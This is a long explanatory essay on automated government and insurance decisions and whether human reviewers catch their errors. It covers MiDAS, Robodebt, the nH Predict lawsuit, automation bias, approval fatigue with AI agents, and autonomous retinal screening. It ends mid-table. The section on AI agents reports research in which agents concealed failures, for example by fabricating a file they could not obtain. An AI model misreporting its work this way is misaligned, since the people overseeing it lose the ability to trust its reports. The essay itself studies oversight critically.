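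Under the existing rules, a careful reviewer could have made a difference in just over a quarter of the cases, those with new information, late information or no overpayment. The reviewer would have needed time to telephone the claimant and permission to wait for an answer. Employees had already been involved in these cases, so the figure is a rough guide to what meaningful review could have caught, and simply adding an employee's approval would not have been enough. The breakdown can't be applied to the 40,195 findings made by computer, where claimants' silence probably played a larger part.

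The silence rule belongs partly in both categories. The rule itself was faulty because it treated a missing reply as proof of intent, which MiDAS could not assess. But a reviewer free to ask why nobody had replied could have noticed a returned letter or an abandoned email account. Lawson made a similar distinction about income spreading. He wrote that it was not inherently a problem as a way to investigate an overpayment, but that a finding of fraud based on it alone was neither fair nor impartial.

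Michigan addressed both the lack of human review and the evidence used to find fraud. A new law required human verification before the agency could find fraud, the Associated Press (2017) reported. Under its settlement with the claimants who had sued in 2015, the agency would continue to seek wage records that it could match to a particular week, send fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delay collection during appeals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Human verification alone would have done little for people caught by income spreading if employees had kept using averaged wages.

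### Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. Under a scheme that began in 2015 and became known as Robodebt, the government averaged a person's annual income from tax records over all the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they correctly claimed benefits.

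Government staff had used averaging before, but they had generally looked for wage details before claiming a debt. Robodebt left out much of that work and made the person explain the difference, often by finding years-old payslips. If they didn't, the system could use the average. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A government department had received internal legal advice in 2014 that the law did not support debts calculated this way. Having employees approve each debt based on the average would have slowed the process, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

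The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, bringing the agreed compensation to A$587 million, not counting refunds.

### Refunds and damages in Michigan

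Michigan's agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. That averages about $470 for each of the 44,100 reversals, but many people had paid nothing before the agency reversed the finding. In the interim review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals.

The University of Michigan's Ford School reports that, while the debts stood, some claimants lost their homes to foreclosure, and others had cars repossessed or could no longer get a mortgage or sign a lease. A refund does not cover these losses, and claimants sought damages from the state in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. *US case highlights AI concerns as government agencies automate* (Cowan, 2019) described the case while it was still in progress. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek money for violations of the state constitution, and the state agreed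 later that year to settle for $20 million.

### Whether the suppliers were responsible

In the separate Cahoo case, claimants sued the suppliers as well as agency officials. They sued under a federal law that can make a person liable for using state authority to cause a violation of someone's constitutional rights. The right at issue was due process, which generally requires the state to give people notice and a hearing before taking their property.

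FAST and CSG said that the agency was responsible because it had made the decisions. An agency witness supported this claim, testifying that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG had also recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, although an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval.

Other evidence pointed the opposite way. CSG had recommended income spreading and helped write the specification for MiDAS, which required the system to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". FAST had configured almost every part of MiDAS, and its contract made it responsible for the letter templates and for making sure the letters met legal delivery requirements. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the questions and notices.

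Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against either company. In the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), he accepted that the agency made the final decisions but held that a supplier could still be responsible if the agency's wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of the supplier's work. He thought this was clearer for CSG, because the agency had sought its advice and could be expected to follow it. FAST had a stronger argument than CSG, since it may have had little influence over the policies it built into the software, but he left the question for trial.

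In his 2020 ruling, he also wrote that advising the agency might not have been enough to connect CSG to the harm. But CSG had gone further by managing the project on site and monitoring the system's performance.

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law at the time prohibited automatic decisions. Lawson rejected this defence because Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and federal law already required proper notice and a hearing. He held that MiDAS was clearly not such a representative. He also quoted a line from an earlier appeal in the case, "MiDAS did not create itself," in reply to FAST's argument that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue.

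These rulings allowed the claims to continue but did not find either company liable. Lawson also refused to let the claimants sue as a class, partly because the system's faults had affected people differently. Some people had found the notices confusing, others had never received them, and the amount of human input varied from case to case. Anyone else who wanted damages from the suppliers would have to prove their own case.

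In June 2023 the federal appeals court ruled on the two agency officials who remained in the lawsuit, the former director and the head of policy. The majority wrote that it made no sense to let a computer program make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent, and criticised income spreading and the penalties. But it granted both officials qualified immunity, which protects public officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. None of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had sent them notices and offered appeals months or years before it took any money, and the majority found no precedent that clearly made this unlawful. The majority said it would have reached the same result if employees had done all the work.

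Private companies can't claim qualified immunity in such a case. The appeal therefore ended the damages claims against the last officials still being sued from the agency that had chosen full automation, but the claims against FAST and CSG remained pending. The appeals court did not decide whether either supplier had to pay.

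## The nH Predict lawsuit and the value of a human reviewer

In Michigan, an employee's name on a fraud finding often made little difference, because the employee applied the same rules as the computer. Patients are suing UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict refused them coverage in place of the company's doctors. UnitedHealth says its doctors decided each case individually. No court has yet ruled on which account is right.

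The first-named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* gives the complaint's account. After Lokken spent a month in a nursing facility, his doctor ordered physical therapy. Two and a half weeks later the insurer decided he could safely go home, although his therapist's notes still described paralysed and weak muscles. He appealed and lost. He stayed in the facility until he died a year later, and paid about $150,000.

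### What the tool calculates

UnitedHealth acquired nH Predict in 2020 when it bought naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. The tool deals with stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to the complaint, it takes a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares them with a database of six million patients, and estimates how long the patient should stay and when to discharge them. UnitedHealth Group's court brief, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), lists other outputs, including how much physical function the patient may regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital.

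These predictions don't themselves end coverage. To stop paying, the insurer has to decide that this particular patient no longer meets Medicare's conditions, one of which is a daily need for skilled care that only a skilled nursing facility can practically provide. An estimate based on similar patients can't establish that, because two 85-year-old women with the same fracture and living situation may get the same estimate even though one has caught an infection and can't yet stand. Michigan's income spreading had a similar flaw, since it treated a person's average income as what they had earned in a particular week.

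The estimate may also repeat insurers' past decisions. If the database records how long earlier patients stayed, and insurers had ended some of those stays too soon, the tool will predict short stays for new patients as well. Its predictions could then match how long patients actually stay but still be shorter than the stays they need.

### Who signs a refusal

UnitedHealth says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work on these cases. A coordinator can approve a stay but can't refuse one. If the coordinator can't tell whether the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. The director reviews the patient's records and decides. The company says no director relies on nH Predict to refuse care. By this account, a physician makes every decision to refuse care, but the account comes from the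 company's own managers, and the plaintiffs have not yet had the chance to challenge it at trial.

Even so, the company accepts that the tool has some influence. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review a patient's stay, and at each review they either extend the stay or send the case to a medical director. Coordinators have the final say over the schedule, but the question of whether to stop paying will probably come up sooner for a patient with an estimate of 17 days than for one with an estimate of 30. Like Lemonade's claims bot, the software can affect which customers face a human decision, and when.

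The plaintiffs describe much stronger pressure. They allege that the company told employees to follow the tool's predictions strictly, disciplined or fired those who did not, and forbade them to show the tool's reports to patients or doctors who asked about more care. Internal documents reported by the news site STAT seem to support part of this. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT found that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

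On a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a coordinator who met it would have almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average of many patients, the coordinator could let one stay longer, but would have to offset this with shorter stays for others. Either version would put pressure on the coordinators, while the company's defence is mostly about the medical directors. Coordinators who can't refuse care can still decline to approve it and pass the case to a doctor, so the target would influence which cases doctors review, even if they review them carefully.

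A doctor's signature may also involve very little review. Another insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* summarises the complaint, which alleges that PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* cites a ProPublica review that found Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. At one a second, that would take about 83 hours. If the allegation is true, a doctor approved every refusal but could not have read the files.

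### What reversals on appeal can prove

News reports often repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that comes from appeals. In his February 2025 ruling, the judge recorded the plaintiffs' allegation that patients overturn more than 90% of claim denials and over 80% of refusals to authorise care in advance on appeal, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). In the complaint, the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

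If an insurer refuses coverage to 100,000 patients, at those rates 200 of them appeal and 180 win. Nobody looks again at the other 99,800 refusals, and the appeals alone can't show how many of those were wrong. The error rate among them could be far lower than 90%, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. It could also be high, because many patients in a nursing facility are too ill or tired to fight an insurer.

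The figure is harder to interpret because the plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth grants any appeal that reaches the late stages, so that patients never complete the appeals process and can't take the insurer to court. If that is true, some reversals were made to avoid lawsuits and are weak evidence that the original refusal was wrong. Winning an appeal may also bring only part of what a patient asked for. Dale Tetzloff, who had suffered a stroke, got his stay extended from 20 days to 40, although his doctor had recommended 100. According to the complaint, he then spent about $70,000 on care over ten months.

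Figures for the whole industry suggest the problem is wider than one tool. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers, reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance authorisation in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals, so over 300,000 refusals were reversed and about 2.8 million were never appealed. The newsletter also cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appeals over skilled nursing stays succeeded, compared with 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. The small difference gives little reason to single out nH Predict, though naviHealth works for several insurers, so its own cases may account for much of the 95% figure.

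These figures are awkward for both sides. The plaintiffs attribute the reversed refusals to the algorithm. But if the company is right that physicians made every refusal without relying on nH Predict, then qualified people who were free to disagree with the tool made these decisions, and almost all of the refusals that patients challenged were still overturned on appeal.

### What the court will and won't decide

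In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the plaintiffs relied on. Two claims survived, breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) quotes his explanation that the court "need only review insurance documents to resolve these claims". In those documents, the insurer told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge wrote that the question was whether the insurer had kept to this statement when it allegedly used AI.

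The trial may therefore reveal little about how good the tool is. The patients could win by showing that nH Predict replaced the physicians, without proving that it was inaccurate. The company could probably defeat the main contract claim by showing that physicians made each decision, even if many of those decisions were bad.

The plaintiffs also calculate their losses in an unusual way. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that customers paid for insurance that included a promised form of claims review, that the policies were worth less without it, and that customers should get the difference back. This would put a price on human review, and it would apply even to customers whose claims were correctly refused. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't revise a price that a regulator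 has approved.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order lets them find out how the algorithm works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement, but it doesn't decide the merits, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes. On September 1 the court allowed UnitedHealth to add its new defence and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court still has to decide whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone affected.

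### Why reviewers agree with machines

Whatever the court decides about UnitedHealth, a client that has a person review an AI system's outputs needs to know whether that person will catch errors. A reviewer may agree with a wrong output for several reasons, which require different remedies.

One reason a reviewer may follow a wrong estimate is pressure. An employee who expects to lose her job for departing from an estimate may follow it even when she can see that it is wrong. Training her to be more sceptical would not help, because she is following the estimate to meet a target.

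Automation bias affects even people who are free to disagree with the machine. A related effect is anchoring, in which someone who sees a recommendation before forming a view tends to end up closer to it. A doctor who reads "17 days" and then opens the file may look for reasons to depart from 17. If she had opened the file first, she might have written down 30 without being any more conscientious.

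Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower process in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Companies automate work partly because people are unreliable at it, then ask those same people to step in when the machine fails. But as the machine does more, people practise less and know less about what is going on at any moment. They are therefore least prepared for the rare, difficult cases the company kept them to handle. The clinicians who became worse at finding tumours after months of working with AI are a recent example.

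Automation bias can affect a reviewer on her first day. The loss of skill that Bainbridge described takes months or years, so human review can work at first and fail later. An insurer might show in its first year of using the tool that its doctors catch most of the tool's mistakes, and still rely on that result five years later, when few of those doctors estimate a patient's stay on their own.

### When a person and a machine do worse together

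A 2024 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Vaccaro and co-authors tested whether people and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. Across more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies, it compared the combination of human and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. *Humanwashing* reports that the combinations did significantly worse on average. They did worse in tasks that involved making decisions and better in tasks that involved creating something.

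The results also depended on whether the AI outperformed the human. When it did, adding the human made the results worse than the AI's alone, but otherwise the combination improved them. This is probably because people can't easily tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. A reviewer who knows less than the AI will often override it when it is right, while one who knows more can use its good suggestions and reject the rest.

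The comparison is demanding. Suppose a system decides 90% of cases correctly, a doctor 80%, and the two together 86%. By the standard of the meta-analysis, the combination fails because the system alone would do better. But a hospital that had been relying on the doctor alone would see its errors fall from 20% to 14%. The same result can therefore support either removing the doctor or giving the doctor the tool, depending on what the hospital would otherwise do.

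*Humanwashing* suggests that better models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes. That could happen if reviewers stop paying attention, but the meta-analysis doesn't establish it. If the system in the example improved to 95% and the combination to 90%, the human would lower accuracy by five percentage points instead of four, but patients would still be better off than before.

To evaluate nH Predict, someone would have to compare decisions made for the same patients by the tool alone, by physicians alone, and by physicians using the tool. The appeals don't provide this comparison. They include only refusals that patients challenged, so they leave out every case in which the insurer paid for a stay the patient no longer needed.

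An average over many studies also doesn't show how a particular reviewer will perform. People may catch errors well in one job and badly in another, and a reviewer with information that the system lacks has an advantage. Lokken's therapist, for example, could examine his muscles. If nH Predict worked from his diagnosis, age and living situation, as the complaint describes, it didn't have the results of such an examination.

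### Human oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, criticizes the rules that require human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that these rules assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. A government that adopts such a rule appears to have dealt with the danger. It can then buy an algorithm it might otherwise have rejected, and when the algorithm harms someone, it can blame the person who was supposed to check it. Green writes, in a passage that *Humanwashing* quotes, that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

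*Humanwashing* applies this more widely. The title, a play on "greenwashing", refers to using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible without saying what the human does. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company has a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. The UK's data protection regulator says the person's input must be meaningful, but *Humanwashing* criticises suppliers and researchers for rarely explaining how they would achieve this.

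Michigan's experience gives Green's argument some support but also shows its limits. The employees who handled fraud cases under MiDAS made the process look more careful than it was. But their earlier reluctance to find fraud had been a real check, so people can restrain a bad policy if they are free enough to refuse to apply it.

In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the patients still have a case mainly because the insurer promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. This complicates Green's claim that a promise of human oversight helps an institution escape blame. The promise was useful to the patients because the insurer put it in a contract and specified who would make which decision. A vague assurance in an advertisement might have given them nothing to enforce.

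### AI agents and approval fatigue

UnitedHealth's medical directors are paid to review other people's cases, but someone who uses an AI agent usually has to supervise it while trying to get their own work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, describes how this affects people. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, who had earlier argued against fully autonomous agents, wrote it with Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society.

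An agent may stop to ask permission before it edits a file, runs a program or contacts another service. To judge the request, the user needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has already done, and what could go wrong. Most requests are harmless and each one delays the task, so users start approving them without paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Someone who has approved 60 harmless requests in an afternoon may approve the 61st without noticing that it deletes the only copy of a folder.

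Reading more of what the agent produces is often impractical, because it generates plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can check them. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan as an account of what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts are reasonable when the agent reports honestly. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not obtain. A reviewer who relied on such an agent's report would have no independent evidence to check it against.

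The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. AI companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems, so if tired users approve whatever is easy to read, training may favour confident summaries and plans that leave out difficulties, which are harder to review properly. This could happen without any company intending it. The paper infers this risk from how training works and does not show that it has occurred.

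Skill loss makes the problem worse over time, and beginners may never acquire the knowledge they need to judge an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence for this general claim is uneven. Some of it comes from developers' accounts of their own experience, and some from studies of other activities, such as an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were not reviewing an agent's work, so the study is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

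The paper argues that people can't be expected to adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and because agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. A mistaken approval is more harmful when an agent acts on it, but users may still be able to learn which requests deserve attention, especially if companies send them fewer.

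### Whether better review works

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi list many ways to help reviewers. The table applies some of them to decisions about nursing stays. The illustrative examples in the last column do not come from the paper.

| Weakness | Remedy | Example for a nursing stay |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the machine's answer | The reviewer records a view first | The doctor estimates the stay before seeing the tool's figure |
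| Too many requests | People approve only what needs judgement | Short extensions go through, and doctors review proposed refusals |
| Loss of skill | Regular work without AI | Doctors assess some patients without the tool |
| Pressure to agree | Employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny | Managers drop any goal for matching the estimate |
| Declining attention | Employers track review times and disagreements | Managers investigate if reviews get faster while agreement stays the same |

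The list draws on research into how people use software and automated systems. Several of the ideas have evidence behind them in those settings, and others are new proposals. The paper does not test the remedies together on people who supervise agents, so it does not show how many more errors a company would catch by adopting them. It calls for other researchers to evaluate them.

Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems that make them think harder, even when those systems reduce their overreliance on AI. Tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and the measurements can be unreliable, because a doctor whose employer counts the minutes she spends on a file can leave it open while she does something else. Planting known errors among the real cases is harder to cheat, because the reviewer has to find them.

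The right remedy also depends on what is wrong with the review. Asking a doctor to write down her own estimate first would help against anchoring. It would do little for a coordinator under pressure to meet a 1% target, because he could write down his estimate and then ignore it. An independent estimate wouldn't help in either case if the file left out the information that made the patient different.

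### What weak review is an argument for

A company that finds that its reviewers catch few errors could improve the review. This makes most sense when the reviewer can learn something that the system can't, for example by examining the patient or calling the therapist. AI companies that require a qualified professional to check certain outputs are relying on effective review being possible. A professional licence shows that the reviewer has relevant knowledge, but not that she has enough time for each file.

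The company could also test the system and then let it decide alone. The results of Vaccaro and co-authors support this when the machine is clearly the better judge, and some medical systems have passed trials in which they worked without a doctor. The test would have to measure how well the system makes the actual decision. Showing that nH Predict forecasts the length of a stay to within two days would not show that it can decide when a patient no longer needs care.

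The company could instead stop using the system for that purpose. If a tool's output doesn't address the question being decided, careful reviewers will spend their time correcting it, and its errors will get through whenever a reviewer is careless.

Research on human reviewers shows that a reviewer's presence is poor evidence that someone will catch the errors. That isn't enough to choose among these options, because the choice also depends on the particular tool's error rate and on whose losses matter more. A patient whose insurer stops paying a week too early may fall at home. An insurer could therefore reasonably divide the work as Lemonade does, letting software extend stays by itself but requiring a physician to examine the patient's records before any refusal, even if the software and the physician were wrong equally often.

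## Medical AI tested for use without a doctor

IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to diagnose by itself, the first such authorisation for an AI system in any field of medicine. It is the strongest case for full automation in a high-stakes field because its maker first measured its error rate in the kind of clinic that would use it. Utah has since let another company test an AI meant to renew prescriptions without a doctor, though the evidence for that system is much weaker.

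### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is a leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans, and doctors treat it most successfully when they find it early. But fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). With the AI system IDx-DR, patients can have the examination in a primary care office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software prompts for new ones if the quality is too low. It gives a result within seconds. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the result is either that the patient should see an eye care professional or that she should be screened again in 12 months.

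The company, IDx, paid for the trial and helped write it up, but it could not easily have influenced the results. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx away from the software, images and results until the data were final. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

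An expert photographer then took a second set of pictures of each patient, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, whose grading has long been the standard for such trials, graded these pictures without seeing the AI's result, and the majority decided the grade. The researchers therefore compared the AI with experts who had better images.

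The researchers measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. They defined the disease as retinopathy that is more than mild, or swelling in the central retina. They discussed the design with the FDA and set two figures for each measure in advance, a target and a lower level that the trial had to rule out statistically.

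| Measure | Level to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The system passed on both. Its sensitivity is almost certainly above 75%, but the trial does not firmly establish that it is above 85%, because the interval starts at 81.8%.

Among the 819 patients with complete results, the system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The percentages in the table differ slightly because they come from a statistical model. The system caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Another 33 patients got no result because the software could not read their photographs, and 10 of them had the disease. A further 40 lacked a complete expert grading. Even if every missing grading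 had contradicted the AI, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version of the system had earlier detected 97% of cases in a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop, which they attribute to the stricter reference standard, the inexperienced photographers and a less selective choice of patients. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 cases in 100, but it missed about 13.

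Doctors also miss cases. Earlier studies used the same grading scale to assess ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly, and found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think an ordinary eye examination would catch more cases than IDx-DR does.

### Missed cases and false alarms

The number of errors a clinic sees depends on how many of its patients have the disease. In the trial the rate was about 24%, partly because the researchers had sought out people with poorly controlled blood sugar in order to find enough cases. Among the 500 analysed patients whom they had not selected in this way, 97 had the disease, or about 19%. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, and 20% of them have it:

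missed cases: 200 × (1 − 0.872) ≈ 26

healthy patients referred: 800 × (1 − 0.907) ≈ 74

The system would refer 248 people, 174 of whom have the disease, and clear 752, of whom 26 have it. If the rate were only 10%, it would miss 13 cases and refer 84 people unnecessarily, nearly half of all its referrals. (The example assumes that the software can read every photograph. In the trial it failed on about 4% of patients, who would need an ordinary examination.)

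A patient whom the system wrongly refers will worry, lose an afternoon and perhaps pay for the visit. But she won't receive treatment she doesn't need, because a specialist examines her first and decides whether to treat her.

A patient whom the system wrongly clears goes home without anyone else looking at her retina, and the result gives her a reason not to book the specialist examination that would have found the problem. The mistake harms the patient, whereas the insurer loses money when Lemonade's bot makes a mistake without review.

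That harm is limited because the system rarely misses disease that threatens sight, and most retinopathy it misses can wait for the next annual screening. If each screening were an independent test, the system would miss only about 3 of the 26 patients twice. The real number is probably higher, since damage outside the photographed area will still be outside it a year later.

The better argument for accepting the 26 missed cases is that IDx-DR could find the disease in patients who would otherwise go unexamined. If half of the 200 patients with the disease never had an eye examination, even a perfect specialist would find only 100 cases. IDx-DR would find 174 if everyone was screened, and those patients would benefit if they then saw a specialist.

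### What the FDA authorised and what happened next

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its results don't apply to patients who come in because their sight is getting worse.

In its *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, the FDA placed the software in class II, the middle risk category, as a prescription-only device. It attached "special controls", conditions that also apply to later products of the same type. The regulation, which Innolitics reproduces, requires the maker to verify and validate the software based on a comprehensive hazard analysis. The FDA listed clinical performance testing among the safeguards against false positives that lead to unnecessary procedures.

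The authorisation covers only one disease, whereas an ophthalmologist examines the whole eye. Eleven trial patients had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system gave six of them a negative result. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, but patients told that their eye test was negative may not know that.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports the maker's claim that more than 1,000 clinics now use the system. The clearest benefit researchers have since demonstrated for this kind of screening is better attendance. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. Patients are unlikely to miss the screening because it takes place during a visit they are already making. However, a higher completion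 rate does not by itself show that screening saved anyone's sight, and the FDA's 2018 authorisation did not cover people under 22.

The number of clinics doesn't show how many cases the system misses in daily use. To find out, specialists would have to examine a sample of the patients it clears, but clinics ordinarily have no reason to refer those patients.

Other companies have repeated the method. A rival system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes in England. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients. When Digital Diagnostics, which now makes IDx-DR, adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, it ran a new trial rather than assume that the old error rate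 still applied. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes that trial, which enrolled patients at eight primary care practices in 2023.

IDx-DR therefore counts as tested only for the patients the FDA named, when used with the trial's camera and by staff trained as the trial's staff were, and not for people with symptoms or for other eye diseases.

### Why the maker should carry the risk

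IDx-DR's maker accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. AI suppliers often use their contracts to leave such risks with the client.

The American Medical Association (AMA, 2019), the main American doctors' organisation, wants developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment to bear liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, because it considers them best placed to manage it. More generally, it wants liability to fall on whoever is best able to know a system's risks and prevent harm. The AMA has an obvious interest in this policy, since doctors might otherwise have to pay, but the reasons for it don't depend on who proposes it.

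A primary care doctor who uses IDx-DR can't check its answer because she doesn't read retinal images herself, which is also why the system is useful to her. If a patient sued her over a case the system missed, she could identify nothing she should have done differently except not using it. The maker chose the training images, set the threshold between "refer" and "clear", and knows from its tests which patients the software is likely to miss. The maker can also correct a flaw for every clinic at once.

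Liability also affects how the maker behaves. Lowering the threshold would catch more disease but send more healthy people to specialists. A maker that pays for missed cases has a financial reason to weigh these effects carefully when setting the threshold, and to keep testing after the sale. It can insure against the cost and spread it over everyone who is screened, which would be much harder for a small practice.

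These reasons do not make the maker responsible for every loss. If a clinic screens a man who has complained of floaters, or forgets to tell a patient about her referral, the clinic could have prevented the harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA in an interview with TechNation, said the party best able to reduce the risk might be the developer, the vendor, or the organisation that bought or licensed the technology. Under the AMA's policy, an organisation is also liable if it requires the use of an AI system in a way that stops others from preventing the harm, as a hospital would if it ordered its doctors to follow a tool's output.

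Even a maker that accepts liability may not pay for every missed case. In the example above, a system that works exactly as the trial predicts still misses 26 people. Any compensation for them depends on whether an expected error counts as a failure under the contract or in court.

The AMA has since become more resistant to autonomous systems themselves. In June 2026 its delegates resolved to seek laws that would have doctors direct the use of AI tools in treating their patients, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), a reposted news report. The delegates also asked for a study of how regulators might license autonomous AI.

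### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it power to waive state rules temporarily so companies can test AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions a doctor has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal.

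The state argues that the pilot will improve access to care. In its proposal, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area. Patients who can't get a prescription renewed may stop taking a drug they need.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs and combinations. Many are for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and depression, and some, such as vitamin E, carry little risk. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat. Both renewing and refusing such drugs can do serious harm. For example, a patient who should have stopped a blood thinner may bleed dangerously, while one who runs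 out of it may have a stroke.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, laboratory tests and changes in her health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, and otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The AI can approve a renewal by itself but leaves any refusal to a doctor. If it approves a renewal wrongly, the patient may take a drug that harms her.

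Doctors withdraw from the process in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Doctor's role in each renewal |
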